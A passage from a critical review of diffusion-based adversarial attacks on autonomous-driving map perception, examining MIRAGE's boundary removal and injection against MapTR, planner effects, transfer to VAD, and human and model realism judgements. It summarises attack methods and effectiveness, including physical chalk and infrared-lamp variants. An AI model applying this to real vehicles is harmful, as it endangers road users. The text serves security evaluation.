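Comparisons between methods show a different pattern. On TransFuser's common scenes, NCF and AFM had almost the same SSIM (0.879 and 0.881), but NCF succeeded in 15% of cases and AFM in 88%. In Huang and Tang's tests, ScoreAdv succeeded more often than DiffAttack, and its images were closer to real ones by FID. A better search can therefore improve both success rate and realism, at least until it has found the strongest failures that its limit allows.

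Diff-NAT's results are mixed. Being able to change the prompt clearly helped against YOLOv3. The detector's average precision was 56.5% when only the code was optimised, 33.0% when only the prompt was, and 22.9% when both were (lower means a stronger attack). But with a fixed prompt and a larger patch, average precision ranged from 24.2% for a dog to 60.1% for a field of sunflowers. So the kind of natural image the search can reach seems to matter as much as the number of images it can reach.

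Yan and colleagues did not measure the naturalness of these variants. Every competing method in their tables also constrains the patch's appearance, so the tables do not show how much less effective a natural-looking patch is than an unconstrained one. In a separate vote, 45 people each picked the four most natural of 16 patches. The best Diff-NAT patch received votes from 76% of them, and all six Diff-NAT patches were in the top nine.

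SSIM is also a doubtful measure of naturalness for road scenes. It compares an image with the original, so a realistic wet road scores badly while faint artificial noise scores well. A stricter similarity limit would therefore rule out many of the failures that a search for new road conditions is meant to find.

### When the correct answer is a road layout

The table compares what each method changes, what it needs and how it preserves the content. The running times were measured on different computers and for different tasks, so only large differences are informative.

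| Method | What the search changes | Access to the victim model | Cost | What preserves the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAdv | Denoising steps and starting noise | Gradients | Three passes of up to 1,000 steps | Optional copying from a reference photograph |
| DiffAttack | Inverted code | Gradients | 10 to 32 seconds per image | Self-attention term |
| ACA | Inverted code | Gradients | 65 seconds per image | Accurate inversion of the photograph |
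| Diff-PGD | Pixels | Gradients | One denoising pass per round | Pixel budget |
| TRAIL | Generator's weights | Gradients | Retraining for every image | Penalty on pixel differences |
| Diff-NAT | Prompt and starting code | Gradients | 630 training epochs | Nothing, since a patch may show anything |
| AdvDiffEdit | Noise | Final decision | 24 seconds and about 1,000 queries per image | Limit on strength |
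| AFM | Inverted code and finished code | Gradients of the Transformer | 7 seconds per image | Small limits on both shifts |
| MIRAGE | Latent code | Gradients | 8 minutes for six images on two GPUs | Road map, low strength and limit on the shift |

Only MIRAGE gives the generator a description of the road. The others don't need one because an image can be redrawn a great deal without changing the correct answer for a classifier. A dog is still a dog if the generator moves it 15 pixels to the left. But in an 800-pixel-wide front view from nuScenes, moving a kerb 20 metres away sideways by 15 pixels shifts its position by about half a metre, which is the strictest distance limit used to score MapTR. Vertical shifts cause larger errors. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, raising a crossing at the same distance by 5 pixels places it more than 2 metres further away.

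Even in classification, the success rates may include images whose correct label has changed. Wang and Cullina count a success whenever the classifier's answer differs from the original label, without checking that the original object is still there. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so an edit at strength 0.6 could turn one breed into another. The classifier would then be right to change its answer, just as a mapping network is right to omit a kerb that the generator painted over. A test that excluded such cases would probably report lower success rates than these papers do, but the failures it found would be more useful.

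A mapping system also does not give a single yes-or-no answer, so to use AdvDiffEdit on a closed one, a tester would need a rule such as "a boundary within the next 10 metres has disappeared". The search would then get no signal when a kerb's confidence fell to just above the threshold. It would also have to change six views consistently, and random noise does not ensure that. Still, for an outside auditor without access to the weights, a decision-only search guided by a road map may be the most promising combination of these methods.

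More recent work on generated driving scenes also targets the planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026) optimises scenes against a simplified copy of a planner and then uses them to retrain the planner. A geometric solver looks for a safe escape route in each scene and rejects the scene if there is none. Like a validator for road layouts, this check removes cases in which failure would not be the system's fault.

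The paper attributes 95.9% of the collisions of the driving model DiffusionDrive to planning rather than perception. That figure comes from a collision benchmark in which detection was reliable, so it does not show how the model would handle scenes chosen to make perception fail.

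## How much do the attacks degrade map building and planning?

Wang and colleagues tested MIRAGE against MapTR on randomly chosen nuScenes scenes, using 100 for boundary removal and 100 for boundary injection. They compared it with pixel PGD at a pixel budget of 0.1 and with their own version of Lou and colleagues' roadside patch. MIRAGE removed more than half of the boundaries that MapTR had detected, and it was the only attack that increased the number of detected boundaries. The paper gives no results for scenes that the generator re-rendered without a shift, so it is less clear how much of this effect comes from the search.

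### Boundaries removed and added

The main measure is the number of road boundaries that MapTR detects per scene with a confidence above 0.3.

| Goal | Attack | Before | After | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Pixel PGD | 8.14 | 2.28 | −72.0 |
| Removal | Patch | 8.14 | 6.58 | −19.2 |
| Removal | MIRAGE | 8.14 | 3.44 | −57.7 |
| Injection | Pixel PGD | 8.97 | 7.15 | −20 |
| Injection | Patch | 8.97 | 8.91 | −1 |
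| Injection | MIRAGE | 9.01 | 10.89 | +21 |

The starting count for injection is 9.01 in the paper's text and 8.97 in one of its tables, a difference too small to matter.

Pixel PGD is the stronger attack for removal. Wang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because it can change every pixel freely. They argue that MIRAGE's advantage is that image filters undo much less of its effect.

These counts compare MapTR's maps before and after the attack, not with the annotated road. If MapTR drew a false boundary on the original photograph and the attack made it disappear, that counts as a success for the attack. Average precision would have separated correct boundaries from false ones, but the paper doesn't report it. The counts also miss a boundary that stays on the map but moves two metres to the side.

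The injection counts are harder to interpret because they are net figures. Pixel PGD, for example, could have placed a false boundary at the target while removing three real ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that PGD and the patch "fail entirely" at injection, but only a count of boundaries near the target line would show this. MIRAGE's increase of 1.88 may count one barrier twice, because several slots share a target line. We also can't tell from the averages how many of the 100 scenes gained a boundary, which we would need to know to call the injection reliable.

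The patch was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Lou and colleagues designed it to change the shape of one boundary on asymmetric roads, and they searched for the best roadside position. Here it had to change the number of boundaries on randomly chosen roads. Wang and colleagues used two patches of 60 by 120 pixels, one in the front view and one in the rear, which together cover about 0.7% of the six images, while PGD and MIRAGE could alter all six images. The patch was also less effective on random scenes. When Lou and colleagues optimised it simply to degrade the boundaries, boundary AP fell by 12.9 points on asymmetric frames but by only 6.8 points on random ones.

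Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *TwinIR* that MapTR and two other mapping models can reconstruct a disturbed boundary from another that is still visible, which suggests another reason why a single local disturbance often fails. Their attack therefore disturbs up to two places at once, using near-infrared lamps that cameras record but people barely see. On asymmetric nuScenes scenes, averaged over the three models, the goal was unreachable in 53.0% of frames with two places disturbed and 41.7% with one. MIRAGE can disturb every visible boundary, which may explain part of its lead over the patch.

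### What the planner does with the damaged map

A missing boundary is dangerous only if it changes the car's path. Wang and colleagues therefore gave MapTR's maps to an A* planner, which finds the lowest-cost route across a grid of 0.25 by 0.25 metre cells. A free cell has a cost of 1, a cell with a lane divider 50, and a cell with a road boundary 200. Curves and reversing add a little more. Crossing a boundary one cell wide has about the same cost as driving 50 metres on free road, so the planner will usually go around a boundary but can cross one if every other route has a higher cost.

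They report three rates, each as a share of the scenes:

- The off-road rate counts scenes in which the planned path crosses a road boundary.
- The false-stop rate counts scenes in which the path ends more than 5 metres before the goal or runs more than 3.5 metres to the side of the path planned from the original images.
- The unsafe plan trajectory rate counts scenes in which the path costs more on the attacked map than on the map from the original images. The table calls this "costlier path".

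| Goal | Attack | Off-road (%) | False stop (%) | Costlier path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Pixel PGD | 55 | 34 | 95 |
| Removal | Patch | 39 | 20 | 95 |
| Removal | MIRAGE | 52 | 33 | 96 |
| Injection | Pixel PGD | 11 | 25 | 92 |
| Injection | Patch | 3 | 5 | 87 |
| Injection | MIRAGE | 15 | 33 | 93 |

The abstract's figure of 96% corrupted trajectories for MIRAGE comes from the last column. A trajectory counts as corrupted if its cost rises at all. The removal attacks score 95% or 96%, even though the patch removes only a third as many boundaries as MIRAGE. In the injection test, the patch still scores 87% while hardly changing the number of boundaries. The rate therefore gives almost no indication of how dangerous an attack is.

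It is also hard to see how removing lines could produce such a figure. Deleting lines from a cost map never raises the cost of any route, so the lowest route cost cannot rise either. The remaining lines could have moved into the car's way, or new ones could have appeared, but lines that move at random should lower the route's cost about as often as they raise it. The figure could be explained by calculating the new route's cost on the original map, where the original route has the lowest cost by definition. Almost any change of route would then count as a rise in cost, but the paper defines the rate differently.

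Lou and colleagues use "unsafe planned trajectory rate" for the share of frames in which a planned path crosses the true road boundary. This rate was 10% without an attack and at most 27% with one. MIRAGE's 96% measures something different, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that MIRAGE is more dangerous.

The off-road rate is more informative, although the paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, a path is off-road if it crosses a boundary that MapTR detected in the original images. In the appendix, it is off-road if any point lies outside the annotated road area. The definitions give different results when MapTR's detections in the original images were wrong. For example, a path that crosses a kerb MapTR missed is off-road only under the appendix's definition.

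Under either definition, we need to know how often the planner leaves the road without an attack, but the paper doesn't report this for these scenes. The patch in the injection test offers a rough substitute, since it barely changed the number of boundaries and the planner left the road in 3% of scenes. If the rate without an attack is similarly low in the removal scenes, 52% is a large effect. With the patch in the removal test, the planner left the road in 39% of scenes, even though only 1.6 of 8.14 boundaries were missing on average. The planner therefore seems very sensitive to missing boundaries, and which ones disappear probably matters more than how many.

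With 100 scenes, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so small differences between attacks mean little. The gap between MIRAGE and PGD for removal (52% and 55%) is well within that margin. For injection, Wang and colleagues emphasise that MIRAGE leads on every planner measure, but its leads over PGD are 4 points for going off-road, 8 points for false stops and 1 point for costlier paths. Its lead over the patch in false stops (33% compared with 5%) is clearly larger than chance would explain.

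Despite its name, the false-stop rate probably counts mostly swerves of more than 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. All the costs in the grid are finite, so the planner can always reach its destination by crossing whatever is in the way. A path could end early only under some further rule, such as a maximum cost, and the paper describes none. Swerves are dangerous too, but they are not the "unwarranted emergency stops" that Wang and colleagues discuss. A swerve also does not prove that MapTR reported a false barrier, because the planner may be taking a shortcut through a missing boundary. MIRAGE's false-stop rate is 33% for both goals.

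Injecting false boundaries leads to a false-stop rate of 33% and an off-road rate of 15%. The introduction also attributes an off-road rate of up to 52% to injection, but that figure comes from the removal attack.

### Do the images mislead a different driving model?

The planner experiments use the same mapping model that the search attacked. To see whether the images also affect another system, one whose weights the search never used, Wang and colleagues gave them to VAD, a driving model that computes a three-second path directly from camera images. They measured how far VAD's path moved from the one it planned for the original images.

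| Goal | Attack | Average distance (m) | Distance at the end (m) | Largest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Pixel PGD | 0.460 | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Removal | Patch | 0.464 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| Removal | MIRAGE | 0.538 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| Injection | Pixel PGD | 0.435 | 0.688 | 0.723 |
| Injection | Patch | 0.442 | 0.695 | 0.738 |
| Injection | MIRAGE | 0.454 | 0.694 | 0.714 |

In removal attacks, MIRAGE moves the path about 7 centimetres further on average than either baseline. Wang and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence that semantic changes threaten driving models the attacker knows nothing about.

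For injection, MIRAGE's lead over the patch shrinks to about one centimetre, and the patch has the larger maximum. The paper attributes the narrow gap partly to VAD's use of several frames, which makes it less sensitive to a change in one. But the patch moved VAD's path by 0.442 metres even though it hardly affected MapTR in this test. Perhaps almost any change to the images shifts VAD's path by about that much. A control with a harmless change, such as mild compression, would test this. If so, we can credit only a few centimetres of the movement to MIRAGE.

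Even those centimetres may not come from the search. The generator redraws all six images, while the patches cover only small areas of two of them, so the redrawing itself may affect VAD.

The distances are also a limited measure of safety, because half a metre matters on a narrow road but is harmless in the middle of a wide lane. According to the appendix, Wang and colleagues also computed off-road and false-stop rates for VAD, but the paper reports only the distances.

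Lou and colleagues had obtained a much larger effect on VAD when they attacked it on 100 asymmetric scenes. The average error of its path rose from 0.77 metres to about 3.7 metres, and the mean AP of its internal map fell from 50.8% to between 19.4% and 25.3%. We can't compare these distances directly with MIRAGE's. The error is 0.77 metres even without an attack, so it must be measured against something other than VAD's own plan, presumably the human driver's path. The errors under attack are also oddly uniform. Flashlights and patches, each used with two different aims, all produced errors between 3.69 and 3.71 metres, which looks more like a general breakdown of VAD's output than four attacks that each steered the car as intended.

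### How much does a tiny shift achieve?

MIRAGE's main results allow each entry of the latent code to shift by up to 0.5. Wang and colleagues tested other limits on only three scenes. They report percentages, which the table converts into numbers of boundaries. The conversion assumes that MapTR originally detected 22 boundaries in the removal scenes and 24 in the injection scenes, because every reported percentage then matches a whole number of boundaries. "Guided" means that the search included the CLIP loss with the shadow phrase.

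| Limit on the shift | Removed, of 22 | Removed, guided | Added to 24 | Added, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 13 |

With only 22 boundaries, each one accounts for more than four percentage points, so most of the differences between neighbouring cells could be due to chance. Even so, 10 of the 22 boundaries (45.5%) disappeared in the first row with a limit of only 0.08, less than a sixth of the usual one. Raising the limit to 0.5 removed only two more.

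At strength 0.3, a shift of 0.08 shrinks to about 0.06 before it reaches the denoiser, where the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.64. The resulting images had a PSNR of 40.8 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 grey levels on a 0 to 255 scale. A person would hardly notice this change if it were spread evenly over the picture.

One explanation is that re-rendering itself causes missed detections, for example because a faint kerb loses contrast and falls below the threshold. The PSNR would not reflect this loss if it was computed against the re-rendered scene, as seems likely. Gao and colleagues measured lower road scores on MagicDrive's images, which fits this explanation, although MagicDrive generated those images from pure noise.

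If this explanation is right, many of the missing boundaries have little to do with shadows or wet asphalt. The experiment would show that MapTR performs poorly on this generator's output. Retraining MapTR on the failures might only adapt it to the generator's quirks, without making the car safer on real streets.

The other explanation is that re-rendering does little harm and the search removes ten boundaries with a nearly invisible change. This would mean MapTR is extremely fragile. But the attack would then resemble ordinary adversarial noise, because nobody could name the feature of the scene that had changed. The term "semantic" would describe the space that was searched, not the change that caused the failure.

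The semantic interpretation could still be correct, because PSNR averages over the whole picture. A change of 23 grey levels in 1% of the pixels gives the same value as a change of 2.3 grey levels in every pixel, so the search could have drawn a faint but recognisable streak along the kerb. A picture of the difference between the shifted and unshifted renderings would show whether it did.

The injection results help to separate the effect of the search from that of re-rendering. The generator re-renders the scene in the same way for both goals, but with a limit of 0.08 the number of boundaries fell by 45.5% for removal and rose by 12.5% for injection. Unless the three scenes in each test happened to react in opposite ways, re-rendering alone cannot explain both changes, and the search must have had some effect even at this limit. With 100 scenes per goal and the usual limit of 0.5, the count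 fell by 4.70 for removal and rose by 1.88 for injection. Chance differences between scenes are a much less plausible explanation in this larger test, so the search evidently pushes MapTR in the intended direction.

It is still unknown where the unshifted rendering lies between these results. If re-rendering alone removed two boundaries per scene, for example, the removal search would account for only 2.7 of the 4.7 missing boundaries, and the injection search would have added 3.9 instead of 1.9. Without this control, MIRAGE could look stronger at removal and weaker at injection than it is. The same uncertainty affects the off-road and false-stop rates.

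The control would have required almost no extra work. Every search starts with a shift of zero, so the program already renders the unshifted scene and runs MapTR on it in the first round. Wang and colleagues only needed to save the resulting count. Random shifts within the same limit would be a useful second control, because they would separate the gradient's contribution from the effect of merely disturbing the code.

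A larger limit does seem to matter for injection, where added boundaries rose from 3 to 11 as the limit rose from 0.08 to 0.5. The images also changed more, with a PSNR of 26.8 dB at the usual limit, or about 12 grey levels. This fits the idea that MapTR predicts a nonexistent boundary only when the image contains something visible to prompt it. The evidence for a change that people could name is therefore stronger for injection than for removal, but the visible feature may look like a boundary to people as well.

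### Does the phrase about shadows matter?

Wang and colleagues then tested the CLIP loss, which steers the search towards "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". If the loss works as intended, the guided images should show changes that someone could reproduce on a road.

| Goal | Guidance | Change in boundaries (%) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | None | −57.7 | 30.5 |
| Removal | Shadows | −57.7 | 26.6 |
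| Removal | Wet road | −53.8 | 26.7 |
| Injection | None | +20.9 | 26.8 |
| Injection | Shadows | +23.4 | 26.6 |
| Injection | Wet road | +23.9 | 26.6 |

They conclude that guidance doesn't make removal attacks less effective and makes injection attacks more effective. They attribute the gain to shadows on straight roads, which form lines that MapTR wrongly detects as boundaries.

It is unclear how many scenes these figures cover. The rows without guidance repeat the percentages from the main experiment with 100 scenes, but their PSNR values match those from the experiment with three. If the removal rows cover 100 scenes, the unguided search and the search for shadows each removed exactly 470 of 814 boundaries, which is possible but would be a striking coincidence. The percentages also fit a much smaller sample, since 57.7% is 15 of 26 and 53.8% is 14 of 26. In that case, adding the wet-road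 phrase would have reduced the number of boundaries removed by only one.

The injection figures look more like the result of a large sample, because Wang and colleagues also report them as 2.10 and 2.15 added boundaries per scene. This is about a quarter of a boundary per scene more than the unguided search, which added 1.88. The three-scene experiment also shows a gain at three of its four limits. But a new noise array could change the result of each search too, and without repeated runs we cannot tell whether the gain is larger than that variation.

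For removal, guidance altered the image more without making the attack more effective. The PSNR fell from 30.5 to about 26.6 dB, so the typical change per pixel rose from 3.0% to 4.7% of the brightness range, while the number of missing boundaries stayed the same or fell slightly. The larger change is not necessarily a defect, since a real shadow also changes an image a lot.

The experiment did not measure whether the guided images contain shadows, which is the most important open question. It measured detections and pixel differences, neither of which distinguishes a shadow from a smear. If shadows caused the failures, we might expect the choice of phrase to matter, but removal works about equally well with a phrase about shadows, a phrase about water and no phrase. The unguided search may already produce shadow-like changes, or the phrase may mainly change the look of the image while a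 different, less visible part of the shift makes MapTR fail. A direct test would isolate the shadow, for example by painting a plain one of the same shape and darkness into the original photograph. If MapTR still missed the kerb, the shadow would be the cause.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

As of October 2026, MIRAGE appears to have no later version, peer-reviewed publication or independent replication. The preprint's header still contains placeholder text from a conference template. Wang and colleagues have released their attack code, their versions of the baselines and the planner, so another group could add the missing controls without rebuilding the system. They tested only one generator, MagicDrive, with one mapping model, MapTR, and left others such as VectorMapNet to future work.

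Researchers have tested roadside attacks more broadly. Lou and colleagues repeated their attacks on two newer mapping models, MapQR and GeMap, and found the same weakness. With GeMap, the patch raised the rate of unreachable goals from 19% to 39%. Hu and colleagues extended the approach to MGMap and DAMap. Across all their models, their two-point attack raised the rate of unreachable goals by 25 to 28 percentage points and the rate of unsafe paths by 19 to 20 points, compared with unaltered images. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

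## Do people and automated judges take the scenes for real?

MIRAGE's images are informative about ordinary roads only if they look realistic. Wang and colleagues checked this with two vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models classified about four in five of MIRAGE's images as realistic, but no people rated them. In other researchers' studies of comparable attacks on image classifiers, people usually noticed the changes to the pictures.

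### Two models as judges

The judges were InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two small open models. Wang and colleagues gave each model 200 images from each of five categories without naming the category. They told the models to act as experts in driving perception, describe the scene, and list up to three signs for or against its realism. The models then had to answer yes or no to whether a human driver would "plausibly encounter this exact scene" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

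| Images | Judged realistic by InternVL3 (%) | Judged realistic by Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched nuScenes photographs | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' own road footage | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MIRAGE | 79.9 | 84.4 |
| Pixel PGD | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| Patch | 8.5 | 0.0 |

MIRAGE's percentages fit 199 images rather than 200, so one answer is probably missing.

InternVL3 rejected MIRAGE's images almost six times as often as the nuScenes photographs (20.1% against 3.5%), and Gemma rejected them about ten times as often (15.6% against 1.5%). The gap seems larger than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe MIRAGE's rates as "on par with clean nuScenes".

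The 200 images per attack come from 200 searches, so each judge apparently saw only one camera view per scene and could not notice, for example, a shadow that stops where the next view begins. The images included no unshifted renderings, so we can't tell how many rejections are due to the generator and how many to the search. Wang and colleagues write that steering the search with a phrase improves realism, but their results do not separate guided images from unguided ones.

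### How fair is the comparison?

The PGD baseline could change each pixel by 0.1 of the brightness range, about three times the customary limit of 8/255. Noise of that size is often visible, so PGD might have passed as real far more often at the customary limit. It would also have removed fewer boundaries, but it removed 72% of them in the test and MIRAGE removed 57.7%, so it could have removed fewer and still matched MIRAGE. A fairer test would lower PGD's limit until both attacks removed the same share, then compare their realism.

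The prompt also made PGD and the patch easier to spot, because its warning signs included noise overlays and high-frequency perturbations, which are close to what these two attacks produce. It also covered lane geometry, shadows and surface textures, which gave the judges some reason to look for MIRAGE's faults. But it instructed them to ignore sensor noise and compression artifacts, so they had to decide whether a grainy image came from a poor camera or an attack. InternVL3 labeled one patched image as real even though its response mentioned "geometric noise" that suggested manipulation.

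The two judges often disagreed about individual images. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given each judge's rate of yes answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The values were low, between 0.12 and 0.18. Wang and colleagues reply that kappa is misleading when almost all answers are yes, and that they claim only the ordering of the categories.

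The first reply holds for the untouched photographs. InternVL3 rejected seven of them and Gemma three. If the two judges had one rejection in common, they would have agreed on 96% of the photographs, but kappa would be only 0.18 because chance alone gives 95% agreement. The reply doesn't hold for the PGD images, where InternVL3 said yes to 52% and Gemma to 28%. Chance agreement is then 49%, so a kappa of 0.12 to 0.18 means the judges agreed on only 55% to 58% of the images. Yet their average confidence was 4.37 and 4.95 out of 5, so the confidence ratings are not informative either.

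The second reply is sound but limited. Both judges rated MIRAGE well above PGD, by more than chance would explain. However, being more realistic than strong noise and a conspicuous patch is a modest achievement, and the abstract reports the percentages as well as the ordering. The same range of kappa implies that only about 70% of MIRAGE's images passed both judges.

### What people noticed

A survey of people would have been feasible, as Baresi and colleagues' realism ratings of edited simulator images show. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) developed a standard procedure for such surveys, which costs about £215 per attack, and applied it to six attacks on image classifiers. Three of these change colours, with SemAdv shifting the hue and saturation of the whole picture and cAdv and NCF recolouring separate regions. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA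 edit an inverted photograph, and AdvPP samples new versions from a model trained to stay close to the original's content.

The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs and tried to fool a ResNet-50 classifier that its developers had hardened against small pixel changes. The study was completed by 346 people, each of whom rated the results of one attack. They saw 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered images, one at a time in random order, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks. Before starting, participants had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs.

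Researchers usually compare two averages with a significance test, to check whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. This is the wrong test for a claim that people cannot tell two kinds of image apart. Suppose altered images score 0.1 lower than photographs in a small study, with a standard error of 0.15. The difference is not significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35, so the true difference could well be substantial. An attacker could therefore use a very small survey to claim that nobody notices the changes, even if people do.

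An equivalence test requires positive evidence of similarity. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they consider negligible. They then try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference exceeds this margin, using two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the usual 5% level, this requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin. With a margin of 0.2, the small study doesn't show equivalence because its interval reaches 0.35. If a larger study reduced the standard error to 0.04, the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.17 and the images would count as equivalent, even though an ordinary test would now find a significant difference.

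Fazlija and colleagues derived their margin of 0.2 from the first three experiments. They repeatedly drew 50 participants at random and found that the average rating of the untouched photographs could vary by almost that much. The margin therefore reflects random variation between groups of raters, and a difference that matters in practice may be larger or smaller. The choice of margin hardly affects the result, because all six attacks fell far outside it.

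| Attack | Success against the classifier (%) | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, photographs | Difference | Flagged by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5 |
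| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4 |

The smallest difference is more than five times the equivalence margin, which leaves little doubt that people can tell the images apart. Failing the equivalence test would not prove this by itself, since a study may be too small to show equivalence. A seventh attack, designed to fool unseen classifiers, also failed the test, with a difference of 1.01.

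AdvPP was the hardest attack to notice, and it also made people doubt the real photographs, which they rated at only 0.59 on average. The participants who judged AdvPP took about 24 minutes, compared with 18 to 19 minutes for the first four attacks in the table. But AdvPP rarely fooled the classifier, while NCF fooled it most often and was the easiest to notice.

DiffAttack is probably the closest of the six to MIRAGE. It uses 20 denoising steps and starts at step 15, so it seems to run only about the last five, while MIRAGE runs the last six. People still rated its pictures as modified. Fazlija and colleagues describe unnaturally smooth textures and damaged lettering, and a generator that damages lettering may also damage lane markings.

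The results do not apply directly to MIRAGE. The hardened classifier forces an attack to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. DiffAttack and AdvPP produced square images of 224 and 256 pixels a side, whereas the photographs kept their original dimensions, so the format may have helped participants identify some of the modified images. The study also had no images that had passed through a generator without an attack, a control that is also missing for MIRAGE. The participants had signed up to test how well they could detect modified images, which makes them far more alert to editing than somebody driving past.

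In MIRAGE's own figures, InternVL3 accepted 16.6 percentage points fewer of MIRAGE's images than of the photographs, and Gemma accepted 14.1 points fewer. If we treat the two sets of images as independent samples, they would pass the equivalence test only if the allowed difference were at least about 22 points for InternVL3 and 19 for Gemma. Few people would call a difference that large negligible.

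### How far can we trust an automated judge?

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rate the images using the same instructions. It rated about 96% of the photographs as real and reliably flagged the images from four of the six attacks, but it flagged only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's. It gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. The model worked well on obvious changes but failed on the attack that people also found hardest, where a reliable judge would be most useful. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen, which costs about five dollars per attack.

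Newer models may be better judges than GPT-4o, but *ImagenWorld* (2026) found a similar weakness when it compared a vision-language judge with human raters. On broad criteria, such as whether an image matched its prompt, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But it was too lenient about visual defects, such as unreadable text and glitches along edges. A kerb that fades out halfway along a street is a defect of this kind.

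Judges can also be too strict about real images. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used three larger models to judge car-camera pictures edited to show fog, rain, snow or darkness. The judges accepted pictures from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based software, which applies fixed steps such as adding noise for rain. But they rejected some genuine photographs, including about 7% of those taken in rain. Ruck and colleagues therefore treat the acceptance rate for real photographs as the practical upper limit for edited ones.

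The best editors reached or exceeded that ceiling in most conditions. This could mean that the judges rate typical-looking weather above real weather. However, the comparison is uneven because the judges were given each edited picture with its original and also checked that the content had stayed the same, but were given the real photographs alone. Ruck and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' assessments with people's.

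The MIRAGE test shows a sign of the same preference. Both judges rejected an untouched nuScenes photograph because of a word painted on the road. Gemma read it as "SLOW" and judged it too large and bright to be natural. InternVL3 read it as "MOTS", which is roughly what "SLOW" looks like upside down. A developer who used these judges to filter test scenes would lose some of the unusual but real streets where a mapping system is likely to fail.

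### Two different questions

Fazlija and colleagues asked people whether someone had modified the image, while Wang and colleagues asked their judges whether a driver could plausibly meet the scene. An image can pass one test and fail the other. If an editor turns a dry street into a convincing wet one but leaves the trees slightly blurred, a careful viewer will notice the editing, though any driver could meet a wet street. Conversely, the judges considered the scene with the painted word "SLOW" implausible, even though the photograph was unmodified. The MIRAGE prompt mixes the two questions, since the final verdict is about whether a driver could plausibly meet the scene, but several of the warning signs are traces of digital editing.

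For an attack on a real road, the plausibility of the scene matters. The attacker changes the street and the car's own camera takes the picture, so there is no edited image to detect. A driver or road worker could find the mark on the asphalt odd, but this matters only if someone is there to notice it and has time to react. Detecting image edits becomes important when an attacker alters the images inside the car, which requires access that MIRAGE's threat model does not assume.

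A developer testing a perception system needs to know both whether a scene is plausible and whether it contains traces of editing. A failure on an impossible street is no reason to change the system, and traces of editing might themselves cause a failure. If MapTR misses the kerb in the edited wet street, the cause could be the water or the blur. A plausibility rating doesn't show which, and a rater who finds no trace of editing cannot rule out one that only the network detects. Comparing the variant with the unshifted rendering would help more.

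Neither question checks whether the road layout is still the same. Fazlija and colleagues require a successful attack to preserve content, but they did not ask participants to name the object in the picture. They observe that ACA's results only vaguely resemble the originals.

### What image-quality scores miss

Many papers on these attacks support their claims of realism with automatic image-quality scores. Fazlija and colleagues compared such scores with the human ratings and found little agreement. Some scores, such as the Fréchet distance (a relative of FID), compare a whole set of generated images with a set of photographs. On the Fréchet distance, where lower is better, NCF came first with 147 and AdvPP last with 1,865. The ranking of all six attacks is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking from human ratings.

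Part of this reversal may be a statistical artifact. The Fréchet distance tends to come out too high for small sets of images, and NCF produced about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP produced 241. Across the six attacks, the distance rises almost steadily as the number of images falls. Comparing equal numbers of images would show how much of the disagreement remains.

Other scores compare each altered image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including PSNR and SSIM, by measuring their Spearman rank correlation with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means that a score ranks the images exactly as people do, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network, did best overall. Its correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA, 0.10 for AdvPP and slightly below zero for cAdv.

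The correlations for DiffAttack and ACA are probably somewhat too low, because their images received only about two ratings each. Averages of so few human ratings are unreliable, so even a perfect automated score could not match them closely. This explanation does not apply to AdvPP, whose images received about ten ratings each.

PSNR is the only image-quality score that Wang and colleagues report for MIRAGE. Of the 15 scores compared on NCF's images, PSNR correlated best with people's ratings, but the correlation was only 0.15. Even a reliable score of this kind would penalise a realistic shadow about as heavily as an impossible one.

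## Do the same failures occur on real roads?

Even a realistic rendering cannot show that MapTR would fail on a real street. Wang and colleagues counted MapTR's errors on unaltered photographs and copied two of MIRAGE's patterns in chalk onto a closed road as evidence that it would. The error counts show that the weakness exists without an attacker. The chalk test shows much less, but other researchers have printed generated images and measured their effect in more detail.

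### MapTR's errors on unaltered photographs

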